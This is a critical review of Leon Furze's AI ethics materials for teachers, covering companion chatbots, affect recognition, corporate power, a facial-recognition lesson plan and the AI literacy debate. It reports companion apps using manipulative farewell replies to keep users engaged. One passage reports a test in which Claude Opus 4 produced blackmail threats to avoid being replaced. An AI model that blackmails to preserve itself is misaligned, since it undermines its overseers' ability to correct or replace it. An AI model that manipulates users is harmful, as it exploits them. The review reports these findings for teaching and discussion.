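*AI and the exploitation of Kenyan workers* (2026), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes a 404 Media article about Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan who labelled pornography for eight hours a day. He then started a second job, posing as an AI sex bot in conversations with lonely people. His two jobs connect Furze's concern about labour with Furze's newer concern about emotions.

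In 2023, the area on emotions was about affect recognition, the use of software to read people's emotions. Furze called it "absolutely one of the worst potential applications of AI in education". One of his examples was 4 Little Trees, a Hong Kong learning platform that monitored pupils' faces and labelled them happy, sad or angry. CNN (2021) reported that a teacher at True Light College had used it to follow his pupils' emotions while they studied at home during the pandemic. The company behind it also claimed that the software could identify motivation and predict grades.

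Much of this industry relies on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who concluded from research in the 1960s, including in Papua New Guinea, that certain expressions signal the same emotions everywhere. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues later reviewed the evidence and, according to a summary by the non-profit Partnership on AI, found insurmountable difficulties in reliably inferring specific emotions from pictures of faces. Barrett has said that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, so software that detects scowls accurately can still be wrong about what someone feels.

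Microsoft withdrew its emotion recognition features in 2022, acknowledging that experts did not agree on what emotions are. Since February 2025, European Union law has banned the technology in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons.

Furze's 2026 article begins by distinguishing reading emotions from causing them. A system that reads emotions fails if its theory of emotion is wrong, but a social chatbot only has to produce words that make someone feel something. Furze argues that companies such as Replika and Character.AI have a financial reason to do this because they earn more when users stay longer. He cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion. The share who used one for social interaction or relationships, 33%, is a better measure of the attachment that worries him.

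The most serious case Furze discusses began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, alleging that he had formed an intense romantic relationship with one of its chatbots. Other families filed similar suits, and in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of them. Furze writes that the lawsuits "have established precedents", but a settlement creates no legal precedent and does not determine whether the chatbot caused a death.

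As evidence of deliberate manipulation, Furze cites a Harvard Business School study of how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) collected 200 replies from each of six apps. The abstract calls these "real farewells", but OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the users' side of each conversation. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a prepared farewell, and two of them judged whether the app's reply was manipulative. A manipulative reply might suggest that the user was leaving too soon, hint at something worth staying for, or imply that the chatbot would suffer. It might also press for an answer, ignore the goodbye, or speak as if the user needed permission to leave.

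In the paper, 37.4% of replies were manipulative (374 of 1,000, from five apps). Furze applies this figure to all 1,200 replies from six apps, but it excludes Flourish, a wellbeing app that produced no manipulative replies. Including Flourish lowers the rate to about 31%. Among the other five apps, rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Furze has also rearranged the paper's six categories, so a class that wants to code its own examples should use the paper's definitions.

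His other figure, that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times, comes from an experiment in which adults talked to a chatbot the researchers had built. After a 15-minute conversation, participants said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. The most effective manipulative reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing". People who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 0.23 messages and 16 seconds after the neutral reply. They stayed out of curiosity rather than enjoyment.

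An extra minute and a half is a real effect, but it isn't emotional dependency, and the experiment did not include teenagers. De Freitas and colleagues also found explicit goodbyes in only 11-23% of the conversations they examined beforehand, though more often in long ones. The audit also cannot show whether companies designed the replies or their models learned them from human conversation. Flourish shows that a company can avoid such replies. Furze leaves out De Freitas's earlier finding that AI companions can reduce loneliness.

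### Power

Furze treats power as the concern that connects the others. He starts with hegemony, meaning dominance that comes to seem natural. Models reproduce the white, Western, male point of view that prevails in their training data, and developers may train later models on that output, repeating the cycle. Only countries and companies with a great deal of money, energy and data can build the largest models, so the profits go to those who already have most. Poorer countries bear much of the environmental damage and supply the cheap labour. The companies then use their wealth to influence governments and schools. Describing AI as "inevitable" makes this arrangement seem like the only one possible.

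In the 2023 article, Furze connects bias, environmental harm, labour and datafication in some detail. He links copyright more briefly, noting that companies never paid for the creative work they used, and does not explain how affect recognition fits. By 2026 he could have added that companion apps earn money from lonely teenagers, but the new article is mostly about corporate investment.

Some of the series' comparisons are too dramatic. Furze writes that Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres, "rivals the annual spending of wealthy nations", and compares it with Australia's federal budget of about A$690 billion. But the Stargate money covers four years, and one year of it, in Australian dollars, would be less than a third of the budget.

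Furze's central claim is that six American companies dominate generative AI worldwide: Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. American companies do make the top-ranked models. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But Furze names no Chinese developer in the article, although DeepSeek is one of his privacy cases. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are now Chinese and only some months behind the leaders. A university with enough computing power can run one without paying any of the six companies.

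Chinese developers still depend partly on American technology, however. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026 that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major releases to double if it lost all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. This supports Furze's view that whoever controls the infrastructure controls the pace of development.

Relations among the companies and with the US government have also changed since he wrote. He said that Anthropic and OpenAI existed only because of billions from the larger companies, but Anthropic raised about $81 billion from the stock market in November 2026, according to the Associated Press. He described the government as helping AI companies by attacking state regulation, but in June 2026 the same administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for several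 weeks, *Lawfare* reports. The industry is still very concentrated, but its interests and the government's differ in some ways.

The idea that AI has come to seem inevitable is harder to test. Much of the advice that schools receive presents AI this way, but the idea fits American voters less well. In November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, by CNBC's count.

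### What the nine areas leave out

Furze deliberately left out the possible loss of human control over advanced AI. In the 2023 article on power, he discusses the open letter calling for a pause in AI development and the warnings of AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He replies that a pause was unrealistic, that alarm suited some AI companies, and that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. He leaves open whether people could control systems more capable than themselves. By the time of the new edition, teachers could have used published tests to discuss this question. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model often produced blackmail threats in a fictional scenario in which engineers planned to replace it. Students can discuss that result without accepting any forecast of extinction.

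Furze covers misuse unevenly. He discusses propaganda and deepfakes under truth, but his privacy and security area is mostly about organisations that collect personal data or fail to protect it, not people who use AI to break into computers. In November 2025, three months before Furze built his website with Claude Code, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used the tool to attack about thirty organisations.

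For teachers, the most surprising gap in the series may be the effect of AI on pupils' own learning. Furze comes close to the subject in January 2023, when he suggests that English classes discuss what essays are for if AI can write them. In 2026 he rejects OpenAI's claim that AI could help reverse falling test scores in Australia, writing that "no evidence exists". There is now evidence of both harm and benefit. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand secondary students in Turkey. Those who practised maths with an ordinary chatbot later scored 17% lower in an exam without it than classmates who had never had one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. Google DeepMind reported in June 2026 that eight weeks of teacher-led work with a Gemini tutor in Sierra Leone raised maths scores by more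 than a typical year's progress.

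## The classroom materials and how teachers have used them

Furze gives teachers facts and questions for a class discussion and leaves most of the lesson planning to them. The quickest item to use is a free PDF infographic of the nine areas, which he published with the January 2023 post. The post sums up each area in a few "teaching points" and, for every area except affect recognition, adds questions for particular school subjects. Each of the longer 2023 articles includes a case study and subject questions, and every question comes with something to read or watch.

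For the 2025-2026 edition, Furze wrote new inquiry questions, which are open questions that teachers can use to start a discussion in a particular subject. He matched them to typical curricula in Australia, Britain and the United States and to the International Baccalaureate. History students already learn to judge sources, so in the article on bias he suggests asking them, "Who decides which voices are remembered in training datasets?" For mathematics students, who study biased samples, he suggests "Can math help detect or prevent bias in AI?" In the article on power, he suggests that geography students discuss "Where are AI data centres being built, and why?" and map the infrastructure.

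The second book's appendix has more than 150 inquiry questions, organised by subject. On the website, teachers can filter the questions by topic and subject, so a geography teacher can find those on the environment without reading all nine articles. Another page collects the case studies, which teachers can use alone or to start a longer discussion. Teachers should check the case studies before class, because the first set included Italy's fine on OpenAI, which a court has since annulled.

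The question about data centres works well because students can look up the locations and then argue about the reasons. Other questions, such as the civics one about how governments should regulate industries "that are attempting to write their own rules", assume claims that a class ought to debate. The bias article has no sample answers or marking criteria. Furze, an English teacher, admits there that he is not an expert in every subject, and asks readers to send him their own ideas.

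### A lesson on facial recognition

The January 2023 post ends with a lesson plan called "Ethical Decision Making in AI". Furze produced it with ChatGPT and published the prompts. He asked it first for an activity of no more than 50 minutes that would suit any of the nine areas, then for a handout of six scenarios with the pros, cons and ethical concerns of each. The scenarios cover facial recognition in policing, self-driving cars, AI tutors, virtual assistants, healthcare and finance.

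With facial recognition as the example, the lesson runs like this:

1. The teacher introduces ethical decision-making in AI and explains why it matters.
2. The class splits into small groups, each with a different scenario. One group reads about police who use facial recognition to identify and track suspects.
3. The group brainstorms ethical problems. Students might suggest that police could arrest the wrong person, or follow people who have done nothing wrong.
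4. Each group presents its problems, and the class discusses them.
5. The class writes a list of best practices for developing and using AI. This group might propose that police never arrest anyone because of a software match alone.
6. As an extension, students research a real case. One possibility is Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after facial recognition software matched him to a shoplifting suspect.

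The third step is too easy. On the handout, which Furze also published as a PDF, the facial recognition scenario already lists false identifications, wrongful arrests, loss of privacy and discrimination against marginalised communities as cons. A group could finish the task by reading these aloud. The teacher can fix this by cutting the cons off the sheet before copying it.

The handout also lacks the facts that students would need to settle a disagreement. It warns that the technology may be inaccurate but doesn't show how much that matters. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people at a railway station, police want one of them, and the software wrongly matches one innocent person in every thousand. It will flag about ten innocent people and, at best, the one suspect. Software that correctly clears 99.9% of innocent people can therefore be wrong in ten of its eleven alerts. Teachers have to supply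 this calculation themselves, but a class that has done it can have a much better argument about when police should use the software.

Despite the plan's title, students never have to make a decision. They list problems and then rules, without saying whether the police should have the technology or which benefits would justify its drawbacks. A teacher could ask students to decide for their own town and defend the decision to someone the software had wrongly matched. This would take more time than the plan allows. If six groups speak for three minutes each, the presentations alone take 18 of the 50 minutes.

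The lesson is also a poor introduction to the rest of the series. None of the six scenarios mentions copyright, environmental harm or the workers who label data, and the one on finance stops mid-sentence. The plan is a usable first draft from a chatbot that was then two months old, but Furze's later inquiry questions are more useful to teachers.

### Whether schools need separate AI literacy classes

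In May 2025 Furze wrote that schools can teach AI ethics well without specialised "AI literacy" classes because "we already have the expertise we need". Nine months later he repeated the claim in the article on power.

He explained his reasons in *Myths and Metaphors in the Age of Generative AI* (2025), an episode of the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast. He said that mathematics is the best place to teach algorithms, science may be the best for data analysis and machine learning, and English is a great place for bias and misinformation. He had heard years of talk about replacing separate subjects with general "twenty first century" skills and had not seen any of it work. He also expected governments to start testing AI literacy. In Australia, he said, schools narrow their English and mathematics lessons to prepare students for NAPLAN, the national literacy and numeracy tests, and he feared the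 same would happen with AI literacy.

Furze has another reason to put subjects first. He told McCaleb and colleagues that AI learning tools involve a paradox, because students must already know a subject to use the tools properly. A beginner may not know what to ask and cannot easily spot a wrong answer. In *Why AI literacy must be discipline specific*, Luckin (2026) also favours teaching that differs by subject, partly because students' attitudes to AI depend heavily on what they study. But she keeps the term "AI literacy" and focuses mainly on preparing university students for careers.

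The best case for dedicated lessons is that a good history or geography teacher may know very little about AI. CIRL, a research centre at Eton College in England, considered leaving the topic to subject departments, which would let each one concentrate on what was valuable for its subject. But it warned that quality would be hard to control, that non-specialists would need training, and that both the training and the lessons would take time from a full syllabus. Even computing teachers have similar difficulties with ethics. Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics, and her colleagues found that the barriers in computing courses included too much other material and teachers' sense that they lacked expertise. Open resources such as Furze's can help with the lack of expertise, but they don't make room in a crowded course.

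Furze trains teachers in AI for a living, which suggests that schools don't already have all the expertise they need. His materials also show how lessons could overlap, since the bias article gives English, history and social studies all questions about whether an AI source is reliable. Unless someone coordinates the subjects, a student could have that discussion three times and never learn about data labelling.

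Not all supporters of dedicated teaching want a separate subject. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *The need to invest in AI skills in schools* argues that every child should leave school with a qualification in computer science or applied digital skills, but adds that AI skills are just as relevant to biology, geography and languages. In LEARN Quebec's *Why AI Literacy Can’t Be Left to Chance* (2026), Amanda Bickerstaff, who runs the training company AI for Education, worries about "cognitive surrender", in which a chatbot's confident tone stops people from thinking critically even when they want to. She believes schools must build the habit of checking deliberately, but also says that a ten-minute demonstration changes how anyone sees generative AI.

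Her two points suggest a compromise. A few common lessons could explain how models work, and students could then practise checking AI's claims in every subject, where their teachers know enough to catch the errors. Furze is right that ethical discussion fits into existing subjects, but someone has to teach the technical part and ensure each area is covered. A full separate course would need more content than some definitions of AI literacy provide. In *Does "AI Literacy" Actually Mean Anything?*, Hendrick criticises one that includes "future-ready attitudes", which teachers can't assess or plan a lesson around.

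Miriam Reynoldson, a learning designer at RMIT University in Melbourne, rejects AI literacy altogether. In *Against AI literacy*, she argues that literacy is about communication, whereas people use generative AI to avoid reading and writing. She has seen students add AI to their work in good faith and show poorer judgement as a result. She told EducationHQ, in *AI literacy is far from the ticket to students’ future success*, that calls for AI literacy are often a way to promote the tools, and that it is wrong to tell children they need AI skills to succeed.

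Furze agrees with some of this. He told Teaching in Higher Ed that he hates the term "AI literacy". When Reynoldson asked him on LinkedIn what he would use instead, he could think only of "critical AI literacy", which he called "such a cop out". In her essay, Reynoldson tells people who prefer that phrase to drop the "AI". Critical literacy, which examines the social and political side of what people read, has existed for about half a century. Many of Furze's inquiry questions already belong to it, such as one for English students about how the language of "inevitability" shapes people's thinking about AI.

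Furze and Reynoldson differ more over using the technology. Furze thinks teachers have to experiment with AI because their students are using it, while Reynoldson denies that anyone needs generative AI to take part in the world. She also claims that using it means avoiding communication, but this is too broad, since she describes her own students using it as a support while learning academic writing. She did tell EducationHQ that schools need to discuss the risks, so her criticism applies much more to courses that teach students to operate chatbots than to Furze's discussion questions.

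### Who uses the series

Furze wrote in April 2025 that "hundreds of thousands of people" had read the original series. When he launched the second book, he said that "hundreds of schools and universities" had used it. He did not explain how he counted either group, and a visit to a web page is much weaker evidence of use than a lesson is. On the series' index page, Furze says that universities have used the articles in discussions with trainee teachers and other undergraduates, but he names no courses.

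The easiest use to document is institutions recommending the series to their staff or students. University College Dublin's College of Arts and Humanities links to Furze's infographic and calls the series "an excellent resource for both students and staff". The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee includes the series in a guide to AI ethics for librarians. The entry, from June 2025, still describes the beginner, intermediate and advanced levels that Furze had dropped two months earlier. *Understanding Ethical Issues of AI*, an online reading list, recommends the series alongside UNESCO's guide to generative AI. Independent Schools Victoria promoted Furze by publishing a summary of all nine articles in April 2024, but this was not an independent recommendation, because he is the named author and the page advertises training events he was running with the organisation.

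Adaptations are better evidence, because changing the questions requires reading them closely. In *An Ethical Framework for AI in Academia*, Tony Myers credits Furze as the inspiration for a set of questions about bias in six fields. Where Furze asked legal studies students whether a biased algorithm was legal, Myers asks how the UK's Equality Act 2010 would apply to an algorithm's decision, which gives students a specific law to look up. He also adds a question on sport, asking whether clubs' recruitment software might disadvantage players who do not look like past recruits.

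CTEI's *AI Literacy and Ethics Discussion Questions* goes further, reworking the 2023 material for health science courses. It changes Furze's question about the point of writing essays into one about why health science students should write research papers themselves. It also has six questions on affect recognition in healthcare, an area for which the January post had none. Lecturers can use the set for group discussion, reflective writing or research projects. But it leaves out human labour and power, so students who worked through it would miss the concern Furze uses to connect all the others. CTEI also presents the questions as a supplement to an AI literacy module, the kind of specialised teaching Furze considers unnecessary.

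Evidence of teaching with the materials comes mainly from Furze. In December 2023 he wrote that he had presented them to hundreds of educators, and that live sessions were always met with "shock, horror, mild disgust, interest, excitement" and many questions. He headed this "Results", but it describes audiences' reactions rather than what they learned. CREDS, an Australian education research centre, advertised a seminar with him for university staff on 19 August 2026. Participants would work through recent cases from all nine areas, connect them to their own disciplines and consider what they meant for university policy. The advertisement shows continuing demand for the series, but not how the session went or whether anyone changed their teaching afterwards.

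None of these sources measures what students learned from the series. *AI ethics education* (Wiese, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on AI ethics teaching more generally. It found that teachers use case studies and group projects, much as Furze recommends, but that most assessment of students was for research purposes. A teacher could test Furze's materials by asking a class to analyse an unfamiliar AI system before the lessons and another a month later, using a handout that does not list the problems.
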